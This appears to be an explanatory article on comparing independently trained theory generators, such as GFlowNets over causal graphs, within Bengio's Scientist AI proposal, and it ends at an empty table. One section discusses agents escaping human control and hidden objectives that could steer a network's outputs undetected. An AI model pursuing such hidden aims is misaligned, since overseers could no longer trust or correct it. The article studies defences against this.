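# Telling legitimate posterior spread from disagreement between independently trained theory generators

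## Machines that sample scientific theories from a posterior

A theory generator is a machine-learning model that samples candidate explanations of a dataset. Each sample is one theory, such as a diagram of which proteins in a cell influence which others, or a short program that reproduces a series of measurements. Developers train the model to produce plausible theories often and implausible ones rarely, rather than to search for the single best explanation. Researchers have built small generators for causal diagrams. A group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build far larger ones as the foundation of an AI system that would be safer than today's.

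Suppose a laboratory trains two generators separately, with the same data and the same recipe, and draws one theory from each. In the first theory, protein A acts on protein B, while in the second, B acts on A. If the influence runs only one way, at least one theory is wrong about the cell, but both generators may still be working correctly. When the data fit both theories equally well and no third theory is plausible, a flawless generator produces each about half the time, so two flawless generators will mismatch in about half of such trials. The same mismatch could come from a defect, such as a generator that can never produce the second theory, and one pair of samples is not enough to distinguish these cases.

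*Posterior spread* is the variety among samples that the data warrant. A *between-generator difference* is a difference between the distributions that two generators sample from, not between two individual samples. To say how much spread is warranted, we first need the distribution that a flawless generator would sample from.

### Bayes' rule over theories

That distribution is the posterior over theories. For a theory T and data D, Bayes' rule gives

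P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / P(D)

The prior, P(T), is the probability of the theory before anyone looks at the data. The likelihood, P(D | T), is the probability that the theory assigns to the observed data. The denominator sums prior times likelihood over every possible theory, so that the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The prior usually favours simplicity. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests writing theories as computer programs and making the prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of the theory in bits. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 times less probable and becomes equally probable only if it makes the observed data 1,024 times more probable than its rival does. The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic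 Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the choice of that language an important question without settling it. If two laboratories encode theories differently, their generators have different priors, and so different posteriors, before training starts.

The numerator of Bayes' rule, prior times likelihood, is the *unnormalised target*. In favourable cases a computer can calculate it for any one theory. The denominator is hard to compute because it sums this product over more theories than anyone could list. So it is often easy to find that one theory is three times as probable as another, but infeasible to calculate either probability exactly.

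A posterior over theories often has several peaks, or *modes*, which are theories or clusters of similar theories with high probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare the posterior to a landscape in which every point is a theory and altitude is probability, so the modes are mountains. There can be several modes because data are scarce or because the question is causal. Bengio points out that even infinite observational data can leave several causal models possible. For example, a table of measurements can show that A and B rise and fall together, but in the standard linear models a diagram with an arrow from A to B fits the table exactly as well as one with the arrow reversed. Statisticians call a set of diagrams that observation cannot distinguish in this way a Markov equivalence class. Experiments that intervene on A or B can distinguish the two diagrams.

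A model that puts all its probability on one of two equally good explanations fits the data as well as one that divides its probability between them. Standard training objectives reward only fit, so they do not push a network to represent both explanations. Learning the whole posterior requires a training method that penalizes the model whenever it generates a plausible theory too rarely.

### Building a causal graph one arrow at a time

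Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are one such method. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with a frequency proportional to a given score, the reward. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to directed acyclic graphs, diagrams in which arrows between variables stand for direct dependence (or, on a stronger reading, causation) and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. There are 3 such graphs for two variables and 29,281 for five, and listing them all stops being feasible at about five variables.

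The reward for a graph is its unnormalised posterior probability, the prior times the likelihood. Sampling starts from a graph with no arrows. A neural network takes the current graph as input and outputs a probability of stopping and a probability for each arrow it could add next. A mask sets the probability to zero for any arrow that is already present or would close a loop. The program draws one option at random from these probabilities, adds the arrow, and repeats until it draws "stop". The graph at that moment is the sample, and the next sample starts again from a graph with no arrows. The older approach, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves from one complete graph to the next by small edits, and it can take a very long time to get from one region of high probability to another.

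It remains to find the right probabilities. One can picture water poured in at the empty graph and running along every permitted step. At each graph some of the water drains away and the rest flows on. If the amount that drains at every graph equals that graph's reward, then a drop of water ends up at each graph with probability proportional to its reward. Deleu and colleagues train on an equivalent condition, called detailed balance, that concerns a single step from a graph G to a graph G′ with one more arrow:

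R(G′) × B(G | G′) × F(stop | G) = R(G) × F(G′ | G) × F(stop | G′)

R is the reward, and F denotes the network's forward probabilities. B is a backward probability, the chance of reaching G by removing an arrow from G′. B is fixed in advance, for instance by making every removal equally likely.

The equation comes from calculating in two ways how often construction steps from G to G′. If finished graphs appear in proportion to R, then construction must pass through G with a frequency proportional to R(G) / F(stop | G), because a fraction F(stop | G) of those passages end there. Multiplying this by F(G′ | G) gives the frequency of the step. Working backwards, construction passes through G′ with a frequency proportional to R(G′) / F(stop | G′), and multiplying that by B(G | G′) gives the frequency of the same step. Setting the two expressions equal and clearing the fractions gives the equation.

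In a two-variable example, the graph without arrows has reward 1 and the graphs A→B and B→A have reward 2 each, so their posterior probabilities are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The correct network stops at once with probability 0.2 and adds each arrow with probability 0.4. It must then stop, because a second arrow would close a loop. For the step to A→B, the left side is 2 × 1 × 0.2 and the right side is 1 × 0.4 × 1, both equal to 0.4. If a lopsided network instead adds A→B with probability 0.7 and B→A with probability 0.1, the left side stays at 0.4 for both steps, but the right side becomes 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The two sides differ for both steps even though every graph this network is likely to produce fits the data well.

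The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides, averaged over many steps. Rewards enter only as the ratio R(G′) / R(G), so training avoids the infeasible sum over all theories. With the priors usual in this field, the ratio also takes little compute, because a new arrow into a variable changes only that variable's term in the score. Deleu and colleagues store steps from the network's own construction runs and train on random batches of them. They mix in some arrows chosen at random so that training also covers graphs the network would otherwise be unlikely to build. Training can correct errors only on the graphs it covers and those to which the network generalises. A peak that still gets almost no probability from the network because training never found it is called a *missed mode*.

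A GFlowNet can build a graph with k arrows in k! different orders, and many different patterns of flow lead to the same distribution over finished graphs. A network with enough capacity has a single correct set of forward probabilities only once the backward probabilities are fixed. Two GFlowNets with different backward rules could therefore build their graphs along different routes and still sample finished graphs from exactly the same distribution, so any comparison between them should be based on the finished graphs.

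To test the training, the authors used networks of five variables, for which they could list all 29,281 graphs and compute the exact posterior. They compared the GFlowNet's *marginals* with the exact ones for 20 underlying graphs, with 100 data points each. The marginal of an arrow is the total probability of all graphs that contain it. The two sets of marginals correlated strongly. For 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, they did not have the exact posterior, but the GFlowNet's samples covered several Markov equivalence classes and several members of the same class, much as the samples from Markov chain methods did.

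The GFlowNet did less well in a third test, on a larger set of 5,400 protein measurements that included experiments with interventions. The authors scored how well each method's arrow probabilities ranked the arrows of a published reference graph above the rest, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. Their GFlowNet scored 0.700, while an exact computation from earlier work had scored 0.816, which the authors treat as the ceiling for any approximation. This score measures distance from the posterior only indirectly, but a gap of that size suggests that the network had not matched the posterior. The authors also report that the method runs into difficulties as the dataset grows.

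Arrows alone are a limited theory because they leave out how strongly one variable acts on another. A follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), extends the method so that a single GFlowNet samples the graph and its numerical parameters together.

### The Scientist AI proposal

Bengio and his co-authors want to extend this way of learning to theories about the world in general. In their 2025 paper, they worry that AI agents, systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals, may acquire goals that nobody chose for them, and they think a sufficiently capable agent could escape human control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would model the world and have no goals of its own. It has two parts. A *world model* samples causal theories from the posterior, which makes it a theory generator in the sense used here. An *inference machine* answers questions by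 averaging over theories, each weighted by its posterior probability.

Spread matters because the inference machine averages predictions across theories. If two theories share the posterior equally, and one predicts that a proposed action will almost certainly cause harm while the other predicts no harm, the machine should put the probability of harm near one half. A system that had settled on the second theory would put it near zero, despite having no better evidence. The Scientist AI is meant to be used for research and as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

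No computer can average over all theories, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the averages, largely from synthetic examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions, using networks much smaller than the leading AI models. Scaling up also makes the likelihood harder to compute. A formula gives the likelihood for a small causal graph, but for a theory that covers only some aspects of the world, computing it means summing over everything the theory leaves unspecified. Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to estimate it instead. The training target would then also be an estimate, and two systems trained separately could have slightly different targets.

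Still, the authors claim that their training objective has one correct solution. For the world model, a GFlowNet's loss is exactly zero only if the network samples theories in proportion to prior times likelihood, and only one distribution does this because probabilities must sum to one. Averaging over that posterior then gives a single answer to each well-posed question. More computing power should therefore bring the network closer to a fixed and well-understood quantity. The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how close a real network gets, and the authors acknowledge that a trained network will not reach the optimum.

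Uniqueness matters to them because they take agency to involve making choices, and a system for which only one output counts as correct has no choice to make. If several outputs were equally correct, the training objective would not favor any of them. A *hidden objective*, meaning a preference over outcomes that a network has acquired without its designers specifying it, could then determine which one the network produced without incurring any penalty. The network could steer events while looking faultless by the standard of its training.

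Bengio and colleagues identify two ways such freedom could return. The first is a question whose premises have probability zero. The conditional probability is then zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. The second is a self-fulfilling forecast. If people trust the system, an announcement that a bank will probably fail may start the run that ruins it, while an announcement that the bank is sound may keep it open. Either forecast would come true if the system issued it. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting inconsistent questions and asking for forecasts on the assumption that the answer will not influence the world.

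Comparing separately trained generators is useful because they have the same target when they share a prior, data and a way of computing likelihoods. Two perfectly trained generators would then have identical distributions, so any difference between them means that at least one is off target. A difference between ordinary networks doesn't support this conclusion, since many different solutions satisfy their objective equally well. Showing that a hidden objective caused a difference between generators takes more work, because incomplete training alone makes real generators differ. The authors call this error *computational uncertainty* because more computation would reduce it and more data would not.

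A related worry is that a sampled theory might explain the data and also carry hidden instructions. The authors reply that encoding instructions takes bits, that ten extra bits already cut the prior by a factor of 1,024, and that the extra machinery would tend to make the theory's predictions worse. But a better fit to the data can offset the lower prior, and data produced by people with concealed aims may well call for a theory that includes concealed aims. The authors ask for more research on this point. Comparing generators would not help much, because if the posterior favours such a theory, two flawless generators will both sample it.

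### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) changes the design to centre on a single component, the Predictor. It takes a statement in ordinary language, with some context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. A step called contextualization labels each record in its training data either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a communication act, meaning that a certain source said a certain thing. A thousand web pages asserting that the Earth is flat then count as a thousand observations about what people write. The claim that the Earth is flat is a separate, *latent* statement, which the Predictor never observes directly and has to assign a probability.

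The paper requires a stricter form of uniqueness, in which the training objective equals zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every permitted question and is positive otherwise. This is a specification for implementations, and the paper does not demonstrate it on a trained system. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the theorem relies on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on such a system.

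The second component is the Explainer. Given a question, it proposes a small set of latent statements that might bear on the answer, sometimes with a structure showing how they depend on each other. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are. The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. For a mathematical conjecture, for example, a good proof sketch can justify more confidence than a direct guess, and the Explainer's role is to produce the sketch. When the record to be explained is somebody's claim, the latent statements must include the truth of that claim, so that the Predictor always assigns a probability to the claim being true as well as to someone having made it.

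The Explainer looks more like a theory generator than the Predictor does, but the requirement of a unique solution applies to the Predictor's probabilities. The 2026 paper describes the Explainer as a way to save computation, with no authority about what is true. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides the work in the same way: the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral, while the one that generates ideas may sometimes produce misleading arguments, provided the estimator evaluates them. Two separately trained Explainers could therefore propose different statements, at systematically different rates, while both systems' probabilities were correct. In the 2025 design, a difference between two world models is already a sign of error, whereas in the 2026 design one also has to check whether a difference between Explainers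 changes the Predictors' answers, as it might if one Explainer never raised a consideration that mattered.

The 2026 design also handles self-fulfilling forecasts differently. The Predictor answers questions of the form "how probable is the bank's failure if the system announces 30 per cent?", each of which has one correct answer. Several announcements may still be consistent with their own effects, and the program around the Predictor must choose one by explicit criteria that people can audit. The freedom to choose, which was a concern in 2025, remains, but it is now in code that humans write.

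As of late November 2026, nobody has published a complete Scientist AI. LawZero is developing it. Bengio launched the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's *Research* page lists the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview and an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no trained system. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no finished algorithm, and they leave its empirical validation to future work.

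Bengio is more optimistic than that list might suggest. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that the approach would not take a decade and could reuse most of the tools behind current models. He said a guardrail would come first, and an agent built on the same principles later. For now, the theory generators that anyone can train twice and compare are small, like the GFlowNets over causal graphs.

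## Separating the spread within a generator from the difference between generators

Suppose a dataset has four plausible theories, W, X, Y and Z, with posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Generators 1 and 2 have learned these probabilities perfectly. Generator 3 was trained on the same data with the same recipe, but it has swapped the probabilities of W and Z, giving W 0.1 and Z 0.4.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
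|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Generator 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If we draw one theory from generator 1 and one from generator 2, the chance that both are W is 0.4 × 0.4, the chance that both are X is 0.3 × 0.3, and so on. The total chance of a match is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, so draws from two flawless generators differ 70 per cent of the time. For generators 1 and 3, the chance of a match is 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.21, so their draws differ 79 per cent of the time. Generator 3 produces Z four times as often as it should, but this raises the mismatch rate by only nine points, so most of the 79 per cent is posterior spread.

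### Subtracting the baseline

The missing baseline is how often two draws from the same generator differ. Write pᵢ and qᵢ for the probabilities that two generators give to theory i. Draws from different generators differ with probability

1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ

Draws from the same generator differ, on average over the two generators, with probability

1 − ½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ²)

Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves ½(Σ pᵢ² + Σ qᵢ² − 2Σ pᵢqᵢ), and the bracket is a square multiplied out. So

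mismatch between generators − average mismatch within them = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Generators 1 and 3 have the same four probabilities in a different order, so each has a within-generator rate of 70 per cent, and the left side is 0.79 − 0.70 = 0.09. On the right side, W and Z contribute 0.3² each, and half their sum is (0.09 + 0.09)/2 = 0.09. The right side is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is zero for generators 1 and 2, despite their mismatches.

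The raw rate can even be lower for a faulty generator than for a flawless one. Suppose generator 4 has collapsed onto the best theory and produces W every time. It differs from generator 1 in 60 per cent of trials, less often than two flawless generators differ from each other. But its own draws never differ, so the average within-generator rate of the two is only 35 per cent and the excess is 0.25, far more than generator 3's.

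To estimate the left side of the identity, you can draw many theories from each generator, count mismatches across and within the two sets, and subtract. This doesn't require knowing the probabilities.

It helps to give the total variation distance beside the excess, because the excess is not a probability. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two generators give to the same set of theories, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over individual theories. For generators 1 and 3 it is 0.3, which is the difference for the set containing only W, with probability 0.4 under one generator and 0.1 under the other. If a fair coin flip decides which of these generators supplies a single theory, the best possible guess about its origin is right with probability (1 + 0.3)/2, or 65 per cent.

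### The same split in entropy

Entropy measures spread on another scale. It is the average of −log p over a generator's samples, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Generators 1 and 3 each have an entropy of 1.280 nats. Pooling their samples in equal numbers gives the distribution (0.25, 0.3, 0.2, 0.25), whose entropy is 1.376 nats. The difference, about 0.096 nats, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

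entropy of the pool = average entropy within generators + Jensen–Shannon divergence

To derive this, let a coin flip choose the generator G, and let T be the theory it then produces. The entropy of T is the entropy that remains once G is known, plus the information T carries about G. The first term is the average entropy within the generators, and the second is the divergence. In the example, seeing X or Y gives no information about which generator produced it, because both generators produce them equally often. Seeing W or Z changes the odds from even to four to one, which gives 0.193 nats of information. W and Z make up half the pool, so the divergence is half of that, or 0.096 nats.

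The divergence between two generators cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. With N generators and C theories, the limit is the logarithm of N or C, whichever is smaller. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for sets of classifiers.

Both measures fail if the space of theories is so large that no theory is drawn twice. Every pair of draws then differs, within generators as well as between them, so the estimated excess is zero even for generators with no theory in common. The divergence estimated from raw counts is instead too high for similar generators. With n distinct theories from each generator, the estimated entropies are log n within each generator and log 2n in the pool, so the estimated divergence is log 2 even if the generators are identical. Comparisons of realistic theories therefore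 need something coarser than exact identity, such as single features of theories or the graded similarities used by kernel two-sample statistics.

### Numerical predictions

Often the question is what the theories predict. Say that W, X, Y and Z predict that a drug will raise the level of some protein by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. Generator 1's predictions then have mean 2.0 and variance 1.0, and generator 3's have mean 2.9 and variance 1.09. The law of total variance splits the variance of the pooled predictions:

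total variance = average variance within generators + variance of the generators' means

Here 1.2475 = 1.045 + 0.2025. R-hat, a standard check on repeated sampling runs, compares the same two kinds of variance.

The law can be applied twice to split the variance into three parts. If each theory also allows for measurement noise with variance 0.5, the total rises to 1.7475, of which 0.5 comes from noise within a theory, 1.045 from the variety of theories within a generator and 0.2025 from the difference between generators. Entropy splits into the same three parts.

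A zero between-generator term is weaker evidence of agreement with variance than it was with entropy. If one generator produces W and Z half the time each, and another produces X and Y half the time each, both have a mean prediction of 2.5. The variance of the means is then zero, although the generators share no theory and their divergence is at its maximum. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) prefers the information measure to variance for the same reason, because it responds to the whole shape of each distribution. But if a user will act only on the mean prediction, the variance version ignores only differences that do not matter to that user.

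### A decomposition borrowed from ensembles

Machine-learning researchers use these formulas with ensembles, which are groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. There, the formulas separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcomes, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) treats the entropy identity as a classical result of information theory, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cites Ash (1965) for it. Its use in learning grew out of the practical question of which measurement to make next. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces that line of work from Lindley's work on experiments (1956) through MacKay (1992) and Houlsby et al.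 (2011) to Gal et al. (2017), who tied the formula to the two kinds of uncertainty.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) sets out both the entropy and the variance versions for a network with a probability distribution over its weights. The epistemic term is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions made with the weights held fixed. By MacKay's argument, this is also how much a new measurement is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights. In one test, they sampled 750 points from a curve whose noise varied along its length, with few points in some regions. The epistemic term was high in those regions, but total uncertainty did not identify them. Choosing new data by the epistemic term gave clearly better predictions than choosing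 by total uncertainty on two of three problems, and about equally good predictions on the third.

An ensemble replaces the distribution over weights with a few trained networks. Each network outputs probabilities for the possible outcomes, and researchers treat the entropy of those probabilities as noise. This leaves disagreement between the networks as the only measure of ignorance about the world.

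### Where the ignorance sits in a theory generator

The two terms mean something different for theory generators. Bengio and colleagues contrast their single network, which generates theories, with earlier work that sought a posterior over a network's weights. The spread within one generator already represents the uncertainty that remains given the data, so measuring it does not require a second network. A difference between two generators with the same target cannot represent that uncertainty.

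| | Ensemble of ordinary predictors | Separately trained theory generators |
|---|---|---|
| Spread within one network | Noise in the outcomes | Ignorance about which theory is true |
| Difference between networks | Ignorance about the world | Computational uncertainty, or something worse |

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, tests an ensemble whose members all have a single correct answer to learn. A hidden coin has landed on one of two sides. Outcomes in one region are random whatever the coin shows, while outcomes in the other match the coin 90 per cent of the time. All the data come from the first region and the question concerns the second, so no amount of this data can reveal how the coin landed, and the true ignorance stays at 0.3681 nats.

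Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. As the length of training increased by a factor of 3,000, disagreement within the ensembles fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035, because every network converged on the training objective's single best answer, a probability of one half. The low disagreement therefore suggested almost no uncertainty about the coin, although the networks had no information about it.

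A well-trained theory generator would sample the "heads" theory half the time and the "tails" theory half the time. Its averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each theory alone has 0.325. The difference, 0.368 nats, measures the uncertainty about which theory is right, and it can be computed from a single generator. Two such generators would still agree completely, and they would be correct to do so. Two good Predictors in the 2026 Scientist AI design should likewise agree, even about things that nobody knows.

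### Computational uncertainty

If two generators have the same target, any remaining difference between them is error, and the mildest kind is computational uncertainty. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), which predates the Scientist AI, distinguished this from "empirical" uncertainty, which comes from too little outside data. For example, a planner with a perfect map can still be unsure of the best route because it has not finished calculating.

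Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, made the split exact for one family of models. Gaussian processes fit curves with error bars, but the exact calculation requires too much computation on large datasets, so users rely on approximations whose error bars leave out the error the approximation introduces. Wenger and colleagues developed methods whose error bars have separate parts for finite data and finite computation, and proved that the combined variance is a tight worst-case bound on the squared error. Nothing comparable exists for a neural network that generates theories.

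A more closely related case is simulation-based inference, where a network learns from simulated data which settings of a simulator could have produced an observation. When simulations are scarce, many networks fit them equally well but give different posteriors for new observations, as *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) points out. Its method averages over many possible networks, with a prior on the weights chosen so that the average is well calibrated before training begins. On the paper's benchmarks, this gave well-calibrated posteriors with as few as about ten simulations. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) adds that the method does not strictly guarantee cautious posteriors.

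Averaging would help only partly in the four-theory example. The pool of generators 1 and 3 is at a total variation distance of 0.15 from the posterior, closer than generator 3 but farther than generator 1. Without the true posterior, nobody could tell from the pool which of the two generators to trust.

Bengio and colleagues introduce the term while discussing a generator that has found a peak but got its shape slightly wrong. They think existing methods for estimating a network's error could put confidence intervals around its probabilities. A missed peak is harder to account for, because only trying every possible theory would guarantee that none is missing. More computation would remove that error too, but only if it reaches the missing peak, so doubling the length of a training run may change nothing if the run never visits that region.

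The "something worse" in the table covers errors that more training would not remove, such as a bug that makes some theories impossible to build, a likelihood estimate that differs between the two systems, or a hidden objective. The formulas measure the size of an excess but don't identify its cause. An excess of 0.09 could arise because generator 3 stopped training too early or because it learned to favour Z for some other reason.

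### What the critics of the ensemble reading have found

Since 2024, researchers have increasingly questioned whether the two terms separate the two kinds of uncertainty at all. Their criticisms concern what each term represents, not the arithmetic, so they need to be sorted before any of them is applied to generators.

Young proves that a common measure of epistemic uncertainty, the information term, contradicts the common definition of it as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In the coin example, this measure classifies all the uncertainty about the coin as epistemic. Observations from the second region remove that uncertainty, but more data from the first region removes none of it. Similarly, a theory generator that still produces two diagrams from the same Markov equivalence class after a million observations may be working correctly.

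Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different ideas. They show that the information term is at best an estimate of how far a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be badly wrong even for very simple models with exact inference. In their examples, the term better tracks the short-run effect of the next observation, which may explain why it works well for choosing data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two generators still describes how they differ now, but these results count against using it to forecast how large an effect further training would have.

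Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, retrained networks on randomly reweighted copies of their data and with different random seeds, then split the resulting disagreement into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. The data part averaged 11 per cent of the seed part on a standard set of small images, 30 per cent on a much larger image collection, 37 per cent on news articles and 66 per cent on 900 skin-lesion photographs. An ordinary ensemble captured most of the seed part, and Jain and Bates defend ensembles on the grounds that this part is the larger one. Their supporting theorem assumes unlimited data and a correctly specified model, and they concede that the second assumption looks doubtful for deep networks.

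Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, agree that ensembles measure the randomness of training but draw the opposite conclusion. They simulated 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and found that a ten-member ensemble trained on one dataset understated the full variation, as did ensembles trained on resampled data. For theory generators, variation across hypothetical datasets doesn't matter, because the posterior is conditional on the data actually collected. Randomness from training is what a comparison of generators is meant to detect, and Jain and Bates's results suggest that it can be large without a sinister cause.

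Their second complaint applies fully here too. In part of the simulation, the true curve wiggled sharply with almost no noise, and all the networks smoothed over the wiggles in the same way. The ensemble's estimate of noise was therefore high and its estimate of ignorance low. Two theory generators could fail similarly if both flattened the posterior to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Their mismatch rate would be 75 per cent both between and within generators, so the excess would be zero and the extra spread would look legitimate. The baseline in the mismatch identity is the generators' own spread, which equals the spread the posterior warrants only if the generators are right. Detecting the error requires comparing the generators with the unnormalised target.

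Young shows that when the data do not determine a network's answer, disagreement between trained copies can depend on an arbitrary setting, such as the scale of their random starting weights. In a linear model with 60 weights and 20 data points, the variance between copies grew with the square of that scale, as the theory predicts. Something similar could happen to generators in regions of theory space that training rarely reaches. A laboratory that uses smaller starting weights might then find a smaller difference between its generators even if they are no better.

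Other criticisms concern the information measure itself. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites earlier findings that the measure is not highest under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators do little better than chance when the outcomes themselves are ambiguous. The first finding is a problem for measuring ignorance, which the divergence between generators is not meant to do. The second suggests that a small difference between generators may be hard to estimate when the posterior spread is wide.

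Christensen and colleagues add a geometric constraint, which rules out some combinations of within-network entropy and between-network divergence when the number of networks is finite. It applies only when the average entropy within networks is at most log 2 divided by their number, or 0.347 nats for two. The generators in the four-theory example are far above that limit, but two generators that are each nearly certain of one theory can fall below it. Suppose one gives the leading theory probability 1 and the other gives it 0.99, leaving 0.01 for a rival. The average entropy within them is 0.028 nats and the divergence is 0.0035, only 11 per cent of the total, even though one generator has missed the rival theory completely. No pair of generators choosing between two theories could reach a larger share at that total entropy.

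## Comparing how often each hypothesis appears

Comparing how often whole theories appear doesn't work when no theory is drawn twice. This happens in evolutionary biology, where a theory is a family tree of species. In *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, Whidden and Matsen (2015) ran ten long simulations for each of 17 sets of genetic sequences, sampling trees from the posterior and keeping 750,000 from each simulation. For each of two datasets, with 67 and 71 species, all 7.5 million sampled trees were different.

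This happened because the larger dataset included nine species with the same sequence. The data give no reason to prefer any one of the 2,027,025 possible arrangements of these nine, so every plausible tree has at least that many equally plausible variants. The number of possible causal graphs grows in a similar way, since twenty arrows that can each be present or absent independently give over a million graphs. Yet the ten simulations agreed closely on how often each grouping of species appeared, with a standard error below 0.06 per cent for every grouping.

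### Marginals and their error bars

A hypothesis, in the sense needed here, is any statement that is true or false of each theory. Examples are that protein K acts on protein L, or that a drug raises some protein by at least three units. Its marginal, like that of an arrow, is the total probability of the theories in which it is true:

P(h) = Σ P(T), summed over every theory T in which h is true

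The fraction of n sampled theories in which h is true estimates the marginal of h. In the four-theory example, Y and Z predict a rise of at least three units, so the marginal of that hypothesis is 0.3 for generator 1 and 0.6 for generator 3. The gap of 0.3 happens to equal the total variation distance between the two generators, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of theories. A marginal is the probability of one such set, so the total variation distance is always at least as large as the gap between marginals.

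Estimated marginals also differ by chance. Each sample contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent samples has variance p(1 − p)/n. The variances of two independent estimates add. If both generators have a marginal near p, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 samples from each generator and p = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, so two flawless generators will often appear to differ by two percentage points. Setting a gap g equal to two standard errors and solving for n gives n = 8p(1 − p)/g². Near p = 0.5, a gap of 0.1 needs 200 samples per generator, but a gap of 0.01 needs 20,000. With 20,000 samples and a true gap of 0.01, the measured gap will still fall below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 40,000 samples per generator.

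Relative differences are harder to measure for rare hypotheses. Near p = 0.01, detecting a gap of 0.001, a tenth of the marginal, takes about 79,000 samples per generator. If a hypothesis never appears in n samples, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its marginal is below about 3/n. With a thousand samples, we therefore cannot reliably distinguish a hypothesis that a generator never produces from one that it produces 0.2 per cent of the time.

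Checking many hypotheses at once also produces false alarms. Eleven proteins have 110 possible arrows between them, and about five would show a gap of more than two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5 per cent, but triples the number of samples needed to detect a given gap.

Sampling from a trained network takes little compute, so these sample sizes are practical for small generators. But with enough samples, nearly every pair of trained networks will show clear gaps, because training stops short of the optimum. The size of a gap is then more informative than whether it passed a threshold.

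### Arrows, paths and Markov blankets

For causal graphs, Deleu and colleagues used three kinds of hypothesis, which they call features. The *edge feature* for K and L is the hypothesis that an arrow runs directly from K to L. The *path feature* is the hypothesis that arrows lead from K to L, either directly or through other variables. The *Markov feature* is the hypothesis that K belongs to the Markov blanket of L, which consists of L's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once the values of the blanket's variables are known, no other variable in the graph helps predict L.

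Two generators can differ on one of these features and agree on another. Suppose one generator always produces K→L→M and another always produces K→M→L. The graphs share no arrows, so the edge marginals differ as much as possible. But K influences L and M in both graphs, so the path marginals from K agree, and a laboratory that only wants to know what K affects would get the same answer from either generator. If the second generator always produces K←L←M instead, every arrow and every path is reversed, but the Markov blankets stay the same. K→L→M and K←L←M belong to the same Markov equivalence class, so the posterior may warrant both.

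### Learned marginals against exact ones

In a 2022 test on five variables, Deleu and colleagues found that their generator's marginals correlated strongly with the exact marginals for edges, and just as strongly for paths and Markov blankets. The test compared the generator with its target rather than with another generator.

The follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, repeated the comparison with new datasets and several competing methods. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the marginals and, in brackets, their correlation with the exact values, averaged over 20 datasets.

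| Method | Edges | Paths | Markov blankets |
|---|---|---|---|
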